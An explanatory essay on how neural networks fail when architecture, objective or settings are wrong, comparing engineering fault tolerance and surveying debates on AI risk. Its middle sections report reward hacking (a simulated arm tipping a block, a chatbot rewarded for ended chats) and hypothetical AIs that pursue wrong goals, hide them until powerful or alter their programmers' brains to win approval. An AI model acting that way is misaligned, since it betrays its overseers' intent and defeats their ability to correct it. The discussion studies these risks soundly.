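# How learned systems fail when their architecture, objective or settings are wrong

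## Learned systems, design errors and graceful degradation

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from optimisation on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, translation programs and chatbots are examples, and nearly all current ones are neural networks. The builders choose a family of functions, a quantity to optimise and the training settings, and an automatic procedure called the optimiser then finds the function they deploy. If any of these choices is wrong, the system may plainly fail, work a little worse than it should, or work well at a task its builders did not intend. AI researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect from a small mistake.

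### How training works

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. It is written f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the list of adjustable numbers, called weights. A small network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by some of the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a classifier for ten kinds of object outputs ten probabilities.

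At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. To improve it the designer supplies examples, each an input x_i with its right answer y_i, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the output departs from the right answer. For classifiers the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability on the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of −log(1/10), about 2.30; one that puts 0.99 on the correct class has a loss of about 0.01. Training seeks weights that make the average over all n examples small:

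L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. An algorithm by the name of backpropagation computes it for all the weights at once, at a few times the cost of running the network. Gradient descent then moves each weight a short way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

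A model with a single weight θ shows how the learning rate η alone can determine whether training converges. The loss is (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3, and training starts at θ = 0, where the slope is −6. With η = 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and the second to 1.08, and every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to θ = 3. With η = 1.1, the first step moves the weight to 6.6 and the second to −1.32, and every step increases the distance by a fifth.

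Large systems are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The loss is again −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. Image models can learn in a similar way, by filling in hidden patches of a picture or matching pictures to captions.

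Reinforcement learning often follows. The model now produces an output of its own, a reward scores it, and the update makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less so. For a chatbot the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements, typically from people who compared pairs of answers. Designers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the total as the model moves away from the distribution of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The quantity that training pushes up is then

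E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_θ and π_ref are the two models' probability distributions over answers, and β sets the price of departure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the distributions agree.

### Where a designer can be wrong

A system's architecture (its layers, connections, normalisation and input encoding) largely determines its model class, which is the set of functions it can represent. Suppose an image classifier first averages the colour of the whole photograph. An arrow pointing left and its mirror image have the same average colour, so no setting of the weights can separate them. Similarly, if a chatbot's architecture admits only the last 200 words of a conversation, an order number that the customer typed 300 words ago cannot affect the answer.

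The objective is the number that training pushes up or down. A mushroom classifier's loss might penalize calling a death cap edible no more than calling a button mushroom poisonous, even though the first mistake can kill someone. A help-desk chatbot might be rewarded whenever a customer ends the conversation without asking again, which counts customers who gave up as well as those who were satisfied.

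Configuration covers the settings around the model and objective: learning rate, initialisation, numerical precision, data handling and sampling. A classifier may be trained on images with colour channels in the order red, green, blue, then run in a phone application that supplies them as blue, green, red. A chatbot may run with its sampling temperature, which controls how often it produces improbable words, at a value somebody chose for writing poems. The term is narrower in dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out the field's standard vocabulary, defines a configuration fault as a wrong parameter setting made while the system is in use. In machine learning, most of these settings are chosen before the system is used.

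The distinction between architecture, objective and settings is slightly blurred. The coefficient β is in the same settings file as the learning rate, but it belongs to the objective because it changes which weights would score best. The learning rate affects only whether training reaches the best weights.

### Component faults and design errors

A design error is a wrong choice or a mistake made in building the system, and it is present in every copy and every run. A component fault is the failure of one part (a beam, a valve, a weight) in a system whose design is sound. For example, a component fault occurs if a stray particle flips a bit in one server's memory and alters one weight of the help-desk chatbot. The other servers still hold the right value, and reloading the weights file repairs the damage. The mistaken reward is a design error. It helped shape the weights stored in that file,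 so reloading the file does not remove its effects.

Safety engineers have long made nearly the same distinction. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, their lecture slides on safety-critical systems, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation at unpredictable times, from systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines such a failure as one deterministically linked to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like can remove. The category is somewhat wider than design error, since it includes a failure caused by installing a valve backwards. Avižienis and colleagues use "development fault" for a cause that enters a system while people are building it and "error" for a wrong internal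 state that may lead to a failure, so a design error is a fault in their vocabulary.

A systematic fault is present in every run, but Lundteigen and Rausand explain that it causes a failure only when a triggering condition arises. The fault can go undiscovered for years, and it causes a failure every time the condition arises until somebody corrects it. The mushroom classifier, for example, can run all summer without incident if nobody photographs a death cap. A system free of such faults under one set of conditions may have them under another.

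The distinction matters in practice because it determines whether duplication, the classic remedy for component faults, will work. If a system takes the majority output of three identical computers, two working ones will override one with a burnt-out chip. But if all three run the same faulty program, they will produce the same wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues therefore hold that identical copies suit physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not development faults that recur reliably under the same inputs.

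### Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is loss of performance roughly in proportion to the fault, with the main function kept. The idea comes from engineering, where designers try to arrange that no single breakage stops everything. (Spare strength is another of their devices: USENIX's *Learning from other fields* gives bridges a margin of three to six times the calculated load.) Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, made the idea exact enough to calculate with. Each component either works or has failed, so a system of n components has 2ⁿ possible configurations, and some of these still deliver the system's primary function. Their measure is

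log₂(number of configurations that still work) / n

It equals 0 for a "brittle" system, in which any single failure is fatal, and 1 for an ideal system, in which any surviving component provides some use.

Shelton and Koopman's worked example is the control system of a lift. If the dispatcher, the software that decides where the lift goes next, stops sending messages, the drive controller defaults to stopping at every floor. The ride is tedious, but passengers still reach their floors. This default has to be designed in advance, and it protects against the loss of the dispatcher's messages. It does not protect against a dispatcher that sends well-formed messages with the wrong floor in them, and Shelton and Koopman explicitly exclude such cases from their model.

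In many design errors, every part of the system runs and does what its builders specified. A network that still classifies photographs after somebody deletes a tenth of its weights has shown graceful degradation under component faults, but the experiment does not show how the network would have turned out if training had minimised the wrong loss. Much of the argument about whether learned systems are fragile comes from using evidence about component faults to support conclusions about design errors, or the reverse.

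### Three outcomes of a design error

In *training collapse*, the system learns nothing useful or its loss diverges. The ten-class classifier's loss either stays near 2.30, which is no better than assigning equal probability to every class, or climbs until the numbers overflow. Collapse wastes time and money, but it is easy to notice, so people are unlikely to deploy the result.

*Silent loss of quality* occurs when a system trains and runs without raising an error but performs worse than it should. For example, a classifier might label 91 in 100 photographs correctly when the same network with better settings would have labelled 94 correctly, and the training log would not show the shortfall. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practical guide by Andrej Karpathy, describes this as the usual result of misconfiguration. Judging that a system is worse than it should be requires comparing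 it with a correctly built one, which often does not exist. Dependability engineers would call this an unsignalled failure, because they use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.

In *wrong-target behaviour*, the system competently does something other than what its designers intended. The help-desk chatbot gets better each month at ending conversations, and its reward rises as expected. The closest engineering concept is what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault, in which the service complies with the specification but the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was a failure.

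The location of an error does not determine the outcome. An objective that mistakenly gives every answer the same reward leads to collapse because the optimiser has no slope to follow. A mistake in data handling can lead to wrong-target behaviour, as when every poisonous mushroom in the training photographs lies on a white table and the network learns to detect white tables. The outcomes are also not always easy to tell apart. The mushroom classifier whose loss weights both kinds of error equally may have no defect when judged by accuracy but be disastrous when judged by the number of poisonings.

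### What a claim about sensitivity must specify

To test whether learned systems are "fragile" or "robust", researchers must first specify what they are changing. Changing the weights of a trained network differs from changing a choice made before training, because in the second case the network is trained again and its new weights may compensate for part of the mistake. Researchers must also specify whether engineers can readjust the other settings, since a learning rate that ruins one network may suit the same network with a different initialisation.

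The size of a perturbation is harder to state for an objective than for a learning rate, which an engineer can double or multiply by ten. An objective has no such natural scale. One could count the characters that differ in the program text, but changing a single character can turn a sum into a difference. One could also count the cases in which the intended and actual rewards rank two answers differently, or compare how good the best-scoring outcomes are under each. A mistake can be tiny by one of these measures and enormous by another, so calling an error in the objective "small" means little without naming the measure.

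Engineers define failure against a stated requirement. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds, so a valve that has slowed from 10 seconds to 14 has deviated but not failed. Shelton and Koopman likewise insist on clearly defining "working" before measuring anything. A car has failed if it has no brakes or steering, but not if it is only missing its radio or power windows.

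Even when "working" is defined, a system's apparent robustness can depend on the summary measure chosen. By the counting rules for the lift, a ten-storey building needs 124 components, and any one of 112 of them can fail without taking the lift out of service. The system scores about 0.86 on the logarithmic measure. But if every combination of working and failed components were equally likely, only about one in 143,000 would leave a working lift, since the other twelve components must all survive. The possible measures for a learned system are more varied: training loss, accuracy on new examples of a familiar kind, accuracy on examples of an unfamiliar kind, or the harm that follows when people act on the output. A design error can greatly increase that harm without changing the training loss.

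## Three views of what a design error does to a learned system

Machine-learning practitioners and writers on AI risk hold three different views of what a design error does to a learned system. Some expect a system that does not work at all, some expect training to make up for most of the error, and some expect a capable system with the wrong target. Each group can point to real cases, partly because they have different errors in mind.

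### A wrong design does not work

In a 2017 award talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ali Rahimi of Google compared his field to alchemy. He and Ben Recht, his co-author on the winning paper, complained that practitioners relied on methods nobody could explain. Without a theory, a builder cannot tell in advance which design changes are harmless, and can only try variations when a network fails to train until one succeeds. Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, a report on a later talk, describes the remedies that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed. They suggested that researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results.

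Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Their dispute was about explanation, and a method that nobody can explain may still tolerate considerable misuse. Rahimi's deletion test could even produce evidence of tolerance. If an algorithm works just as well without one of its parts, its designers included something useless without making the algorithm worse.

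More direct evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network. Alex Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) describes his attempt to reproduce a published algorithm at Google. He expected it to take two or three weeks, but it took six because of several software bugs, even though the algorithm's first author was an intern in the same group. One test task was to hold a simulated pendulum upright, with three numbers as input and one, the torque, as output. After fixing the bugs, Irpan ran the program ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Three of the ten runs failed.

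Irpan also cites a 2018 paper by Henderson and colleagues, who found that multiplying the reward by a constant can change performance significantly. In theory, this should be harmless because the same behaviour still scores best.

Irpan's explanation is that a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, and it gets back only a single number. If it happens to act well early on, it soon has good data to learn from. If it never does, training makes its bad actions more and more probable, and it learns nothing. In supervised learning, every example comes with its right answer, and the data stay good however bad the network is. Irpan therefore limits his pessimism to reinforcement learning. He writes that in supervised learning a small change in the settings makes only a small difference to performance, and that if his own supervised code failed to beat chance in 30% of runs, he would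 be confident it had a bug.

Irpan's account is also old. Two years later Chen Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied that new methods had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list. Irpan himself had suggested starting with supervised learning and using reinforcement learning only for the final adjustment, which is roughly what chatbot developers now do. His failure rates apply to networks that start from random weights, so they are a poor guide to a language model that already writes well before reinforcement learning begins.

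### Training absorbs the error

Irpan quotes an online comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that draws the same contrast. Karpathy wrote that supervised learning "wants to work" and usually gives something better than random output even if the builder makes a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". The first half has since become a saying, "neural nets want to work", which people usually repeat without the exception for reinforcement learning.

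Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, applies the saying to an experience of his own, which Liu (2024) retells in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. Around 2019, Branwen and others trained image generators with a public implementation of a design called BigGAN. The networks produced pictures, but not as good as those of the original BigGAN, and the team found out why only after it had disbanded. The code mishandled a scaling factor, so the networks effectively started out multiplied by zero. Such a factor is normally learned like any other weight, which would explain how training could raise it and the networks could recover.

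*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes silent loss of quality as the usual result of misconfiguration, and gives examples of how a network gets around a bug. Engineers often enlarge a set of images by adding mirror images. If the task is to tell left-pointing arrows from right-pointing ones, the programmer has to swap the label when flipping the image, and may forget to. Karpathy reports that the network can still work well, because it learns to detect the mirrored images and reverse its answer for them. (This presumably requires some other clue that an image is mirrored, such as backwards lettering.) In another common bug, the code accidentally mixes information between the separate examples in a batch, and the network typically learns to ignore what comes from the other examples.

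A model with one weight, w, shows why this happens. The output should be w, and the right answer is 3. Suppose a bug halves the output, to w/2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the program as written, including the bug, so training moves the weight towards 6, where the output is 3. If both versions start at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the correct program outputs 2.97 after 20 steps and the buggy one outputs 1.92. The buggy one reaches 2.98 after 100 steps. An engineer who stopped at step 20 would have a model that had clearly learned something but was worse than it should be. A conventional program with the same bug would always give half the right answer, because nothing in it adjusts to the result.

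The network can compensate only if some setting of its weights undoes the mistake and gradient descent reaches that setting. Compensation may also use up weights that would otherwise have improved the result. Bernard Widrow, who helped build the early machines that ran despite miswiring, said that such a system loses capacity but does not fail.

Reinforcement learning systems sometimes learn despite errors too. Liu describes a 2022 course at Berkeley in which students had to train a simulated runner to score above 300. His program learned, but its score swung between about 250 and 300, and he passed by trying many random seeds and submitting the best result. After the deadline, the professor announced an error in the code he had given the students. One line replayed past experience in its original order instead of a random one. With that line corrected, the score rose smoothly to 350.

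These are anecdotes, and the collection is probably lopsided. People are less likely to report a bug that stops training altogether, because it gets fixed quickly and there is little to tell. But bugs that nobody ever found are missing too, and all of those must have left a system that seemed to work. In *Techniques for debugging neural networks*, the engineer jbetker (2023) notes that even a deeply flawed network will often do better than chance, so when a new idea performs poorly, it is hard to know whether the idea is bad or the implementation is faulty.

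### Training pursues the wrong target

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that the main danger is misstated objectives. Training improves whatever the designers score. If the score leaves out something people care about, a strong optimiser will sacrifice it for even a small gain in the score.

Suppose a robot divides a ten-hour day between delivering parcels and packing them carefully. If it spends t hours on delivery, the benefit to its owner is t(10 − t), but its reward is t. Training that starts at t = 2 at first raises both the reward and the benefit, which goes from 16 to 25 at t = 5. Further training raises the reward to its maximum of 10 but reduces the benefit to zero. A robot that chose t at random would average a benefit of about 16.7. Better optimisation therefore makes this error more harmful, whereas it fixed the halved output in the one-weight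 model.

Irpan describes a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a simulated arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. For the lifting stage, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. In some runs the arm learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. Irpan thinks misstated rewards obviously lead to odd behaviour, and he sees no need for stories about superintelligent paperclip makers when present-day examples are so common. But he calls such cases the exception. In his experience, the reward is more often fine and training gets stuck on poor behaviour, such as a simulated runner that moves forward while lying on its back.

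Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has focused on how hard it is to state what people value. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* he imagines a device that resets time until an outcome with a high score occurs. For safety it has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it scores terribly. A burning beam kills the user just before he can reach the button. This outcome scores very well because the button goes unpressed, even though nobody wanted it.

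Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also argue that a correct objective would not be enough, because a trained system may end up with goals that differ from it. Training checks only what the system does on the training examples, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour on those examples. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes this step in the argument it disputes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) rejects, for all realistic settings, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its stated objective, which it calls the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". It cites three standard sources of error: the model class may not contain the best function, a finite set of examples may misrepresent the world, and the optimiser may stop short of the best weights.

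However, those three errors are ordinary, and Karpathy would expect them to leave a model slightly worse at its task. They show that a trained model will miss its objective. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that it will competently pursue some other goal, which requires separate evidence.

### The argument that a faulty system would be too incompetent to be dangerous

Some critics of Yudkowsky find reassurance in the idea that bad designs do not work. Alexander Kruel, who has written many criticisms of AI-risk arguments, compares the feared AI with ordinary software. A program with a mistake usually crashes, freezes or otherwise impairs itself, and a faulty self-driving car stops or hits something. Kruel finds it implausible that an AI would have a mistake only in its goals while everything else about it worked superhumanly well. He thinks that few possible designs would produce superhuman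 intelligence, and that designers precise enough to achieve one would also be good at preventing errors.

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, makes a related argument about an imaginary AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness, and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. If the AI is superintelligent, Loosemore reasons, it knows that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers' protests give it overwhelming evidence that this plan is such a mistake. If it carries on anyway, it must be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore doubts that it would make this mistake only once. It would have ignored inconvenient facts throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

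*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader's comment on the essay, argues that Yudkowsky makes no such assumption. The AI he imagines listens to the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers made a mistake. Its beliefs are consistent, and it carries on because its goal is happiness as the program defines it, not as the programmers intended it.

This reply seems right within its scope, and the way training works supports it. A language model that misunderstands what people mean will predict their words badly, and training will correct the misunderstanding. Training does not correct a mistake in the score, because it uses the score to identify mistakes. A system can therefore be competent and still have the wrong target, as happened when OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with its reward reversed and the model went on writing fluently. Kruel's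 comparison with crashing software fits errors that damage a system's ability to learn and predict, but not errors in the goal it is trained to pursue.

Loosemore's point about development is harder to dismiss. People test AI systems for years and discard those that behave absurdly, so a badly wrong goal would have to stay hidden for a long time to survive. Yudkowsky thinks it could. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, he imagines an AI that learned from photographs to value smiling faces. It seems to work well while it is weak, but fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles once it has the power. Loosemore answers that designers can add code that checks every plan with the programmers, and can give that code final authority. Yudkowsky objects that an AI that wants its programmers' approval might alter their brains to get it. Loosemore replies that it would have to ask permission for that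 as well. But his safeguard works only if the designers specify the checking correctly, and they could make a mistake there too.

Loosemore blames the danger on designs that store goals as explicit statements and follow them literally. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, and he expects these to be flexible and insensitive to noise. Modern neural networks look more like his alternative than like the logical machines he criticises. But developers who train them with reinforcement learning usually combine everything into one score, which brings back the single point of failure he wanted to avoid.

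### Where the views are compatible and where they conflict

The one-weight model can produce all three outcomes. If a bug halves the output, training makes up for it. If a bug multiplies the output by a fixed zero, the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. If somebody types −3 instead of 3 as the right answer, the model reaches −3 as fast as it would have reached 3, with the same loss at every step. Irpan's failed runs, Karpathy's mirrored images and Popov's block therefore don't contradict one another. The outcome depends on whether the error cuts off the information that training needs, leaves the weights able to undo it, or changes which behaviour scores best.

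Even so, the people quoted here disagree about several things that this distinction does not settle.

1. Kruel assumes that faulty engineered systems tend to break down harmlessly, and writers who call AI fragile often assume that engineered systems are sturdier. Evidence about component faults settles neither claim.
2. An unsuitable architecture might prevent learning or merely make it slower and more expensive. Karpathy's advice is to copy the simplest architecture that has worked on a similar problem, which implies that home-made ones often disappoint, but not how badly.
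3. The range of workable settings may be wide or narrow. Karpathy finds that it depends on the optimiser: Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, forgives a bad learning rate, while the plainer method often gives slightly better image classifiers but only within a much narrower range.
4. If training hides mistakes, engineers need some way to find them. Karpathy thinks that careful checks catch many bugs. Yudkowsky's worry is about an error that shows no symptoms until the system is powerful.
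5. Nobody disputes that a misstated objective can produce strange behaviour. Irpan and Yudkowsky differ over how often this happens compared with plain failure, and it is also unclear whether a small misstatement spoils a little of a system's behaviour or most of it.
6. A network might learn human values about as well as it learns human faces, with small errors that do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that with values a near miss could be as bad as a complete one.

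## Whether engineered systems tolerate design errors any better

Engineers have good methods for making systems tolerate certain kinds of design error, but not others, and a few very refined designs are extremely sensitive to errors. Kruel is therefore not quite right to expect faulty machines to break down harmlessly, and neither are writers who call AI fragile by contrast with a well-built bridge, as they often do.

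### How engineers build in tolerance

The simplest method is the safety factor, the spare strength that structural engineers have given bridges since the 1800s, when about a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed. Suppose an engineer calculates a load of 100 tonnes and builds for 400. The bridge will survive a few rusted beams, and it will also survive if the engineer underestimated the weight of the trains and the real load is 250 tonnes. The spare strength helps regardless of why the load is higher than expected, so it covers design errors as well as component faults. However, it only covers errors that amount to a wrong number, and only when that number is wrong by less than the safety factor.

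Extra strength helps much less against a force that the engineer left out. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State treated wind as a steady push, and the bridge could bear the steady pressure of far stronger winds than the one of about 68 km/h that destroyed it in November 1940. But its deck was slender and flexible. Once the deck began to twist, the twisting changed the airflow in a way that drove the motion further, until the deck tore apart.

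Ductile materials also help with some design errors. Overloaded structural steel bends and stretches before it breaks, whereas glass or cast iron snaps. If a designer makes one steel beam too thin, it sags, the neighbouring beams take part of its load, and people have a chance to notice. If the designer makes all the beams too thin, the neighbouring beams have no spare strength, but the sagging still gives a warning.

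Redundancy protects against a narrower range of faults. Three computers that vote can override a broken chip in one of them, but not a mistake in the program they all run. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical guidance units with software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the program grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup unit shut down, the main unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up within a minute of lift-off.

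### An optimal controller without a guaranteed margin

Machines that correct themselves, such as autopilots, need a different kind of reserve. A feedback controller measures how far a system is from where it should be and corrects the difference. If the corrections are too strong, each one overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the swings grow, much as gradient descent diverges when the learning rate is too high. The gain margin is the factor by which the machine's response can differ from what the designer assumed before the system becomes unstable. With an upper gain margin of 2, a motor can respond almost twice as strongly as the designer's model predicts and the system will remain stable, whether the motor has changed with age or the designer's figure was wrong from the start.

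By the 1970s control engineers could calculate controllers that were optimal for a given model. One of these, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It assumes that the controller can measure every relevant variable. Theorists had proved that it stays stable if the real response is more than half the assumed one, with no upper limit. Because real sensors are noisy and measure only some of the variables, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from the noisy measurements. The combination is still optimal for the model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

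Doyle, who was then at Honeywell, proved this with an example. His system has two variables, of which the controller can measure one, and it runs away if nobody controls it. Let m be the real response divided by the assumed response, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Let f be the strength of the regulator's feedback and d the strength of the filter's corrections. Stability requires both

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

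and

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). In this example f and d are always greater than 4, so a response 6.25% stronger than assumed is enough to make the system unstable. If f and d are both 100, a response 0.01% stronger is enough. Both grow without limit as the designer puts less weight on saving control effort and assumes larger disturbances, so the margin can be arbitrarily small. Doyle notes that engineers had often made these same adjustments hoping to make a controller less sensitive.

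The example proves that optimality doesn't guarantee a margin, but not that LQG controllers are usually fragile. Industry uses them widely, and a designer can often recover the margin. In Doyle's system, the disturbance acts on both variables. If the designer instead builds the filter as though a very large disturbance entered only where the control does, the controller tolerates a response anywhere from about half to more than 100 times the assumed one. A conventional controller tuned by a simple rule, and not designed to be optimal in this sense, tolerates any response above a third of the assumed one. Doyle advised LQG designers to check the margins of each design.

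### A forest planted for the expected sparks

Twenty years later Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson argued that this pattern is common in systems that people or evolution have tuned for high performance. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they claim that such systems cope well with the disturbances they were tuned for but are hypersensitive to "design flaws and unanticipated perturbations". They illustrate this with a toy model of a forest.

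The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one cell and starts a fire only if that cell holds a tree. The fire then spreads to every tree connected to that one through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

If the forester plants at random, trees at low densities stand in small clusters and fires stay small, so planting more trees raises the yield. At a density of about 59%, one cluster begins to stretch across the whole grid, and a single spark can burn much of the forest. Beyond that density, extra trees lower the yield, which falls towards zero as the grid fills.

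If the forester knows where sparks are likely to land, planting can be designed around them. In Carlson and Doyle's example, sparks land mostly near one corner. Their procedure starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. This produces compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with smaller blocks where sparks are more common. Yields exceed 0.9, well beyond what random planting can reach. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best block size for a smoothed version of the model. In two dimensions, the best area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local probability of a spark, so blocks should have four times the area where sparks are eight times rarer.

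The weakness is in the firebreaks, because a tree standing in one lets the fire cross into the next block. For example, in a strip of 100 cells, nine sparks in ten might land among the first nine cells and the rest among the last 90. A forester who can leave only one cell empty as a firebreak chooses the tenth. Nine times out of ten the fire burns nine trees, and otherwise it burns 90, so on average 17.1 trees burn and about 82 survive. If somebody plants a tree in the tenth cell, every spark burns the entire strip.

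A wrong assumption about the sparks is almost as harmful. If they land evenly along the strip, the forest with its firebreak intact keeps only about 17 trees on average. A strip with trees in a random half of its cells is a worse design, but it keeps about 48 under either pattern of sparks, and one extra tree hardly changes that.

Carlson and Doyle see the same combination in real technology. The internet tolerates component faults, such as the loss of a router or a line, but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software, which are design errors. They also list the Ariane 5 crash as an example.

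The toy forest cannot show how fragile real systems are, and Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not represent any specific one. Newman and colleagues point out that real forest fire sizes follow a quite different distribution from the one the model predicts. A later paper, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, finds a flaw in the grid. On a very large grid, firebreaks one cell wide take up almost no room, so the forester can have as many as needed. The yield then approaches 1 for any pattern of sparks, and the compromise the model was meant to illustrate disappears.

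Newman and colleagues also show that a designer can avoid much of the danger by giving up a little yield. Their forester gives extra weight to large losses instead of maximising the average yield. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the most cautious setting they report lowers the average yield from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroy everything no longer occur. The largest blocks are also smaller in this design, so a gap in a firebreak joins less forest together. Newman and colleagues therefore expect the cautious design to tolerate design errors better too, but they call this a conjecture and did not test it. A bridge builder similarly pays for steel that would be unnecessary if every calculation were right.

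### Machines that ran with defective parts

Early neural networks had no calculated reserve, but some worked despite serious defects. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of AI research, built SNARC, a machine with 40 artificial neurons that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. Liu reprints Minsky's recollections from a 1981 magazine profile. SNARC had nearly 300 vacuum tubes and thousands of soldered connections, and something in it was usually broken. Because the wiring was random, one dead neuron made little difference. Minsky did not think his team had ever completely debugged it. An accident in the design put several simulated rats in the maze at once, but the simulation still worked, and when one rat found a good path, the others tended to follow it.

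Bernard Widrow's group finished Madaline I, a pattern-recognition machine, the night before a technical meeting in the early 1960s. The machine performed well there, but the group later found that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective, with short circuits, bad solder joints and reversed connections.

Madaline had these faults while it was learning. A backward connection reverses the sign of a signal, and learning can make up for this by reversing the sign of the weight, as the one-weight model made up for a halved output. If somebody had reversed a quarter of the connections after training, the weights would have suited the old wiring, and Madaline would probably have performed badly until it learned again. Widrow's story is therefore evidence that training can work around mistakes in construction, but not good evidence that a finished network can survive damage. Neither builder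 measured how much better an intact machine would have done.

In 1986 the connectionists, psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with neural networks, made the stronger claim that graceful degradation is a natural property of networks that spread each piece of knowledge over many connections. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 signals of 0.01 each, for a total of 10. If ten connections fail, the total is still 9.9. But this depends on the signals being of similar size. If one connection supplies 9 of the 10 units, an engineer could cut many others at random with little effect, but cutting that one would lower the total by 9.

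### Deleting layers and weights from language models

Large language models can still work after losing many of their layers. Each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so the layer after a removed one still receives roughly the input it needs. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that researchers removed up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed. They mostly removed deep layers, which change the list least, and then trained the model briefly to repair the damage. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that a model kept about 90% of its performance after losing layers that held about 25% of its weights.

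Other experiments give similar figures. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), researchers cut layers from several models and then retrained them to represent the meaning of texts. The final loss rose little until they had removed 30–40% of a model, and much more as they approached 90%. The loss depended more on how many weights were left than on the share removed, and it rose sharply when about one billion remained. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could delete the smallest 30–50% of individual weights without retraining, but performance collapsed quickly beyond a threshold.

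This is tolerance, but in most cases performance stays nearly level and then drops, rather than degrading gracefully in proportion to the fault. An engineer who sees no harm after removing 30% of a model therefore cannot infer what will happen at 55%. Performance may also look level partly because of the tests used. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* suggests that deep layers matter for mathematical reasoning, which a quiz about facts would not reveal. Where researchers retrained the model after cutting it, they measured how well it recovers rather than how well it runs while damaged.

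Some models stop working properly when a single weight is removed. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-7B to zero. Its average score on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, which they describe as guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among) rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept this "super weight" and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, the average score was 69% and the perplexity 6.08.

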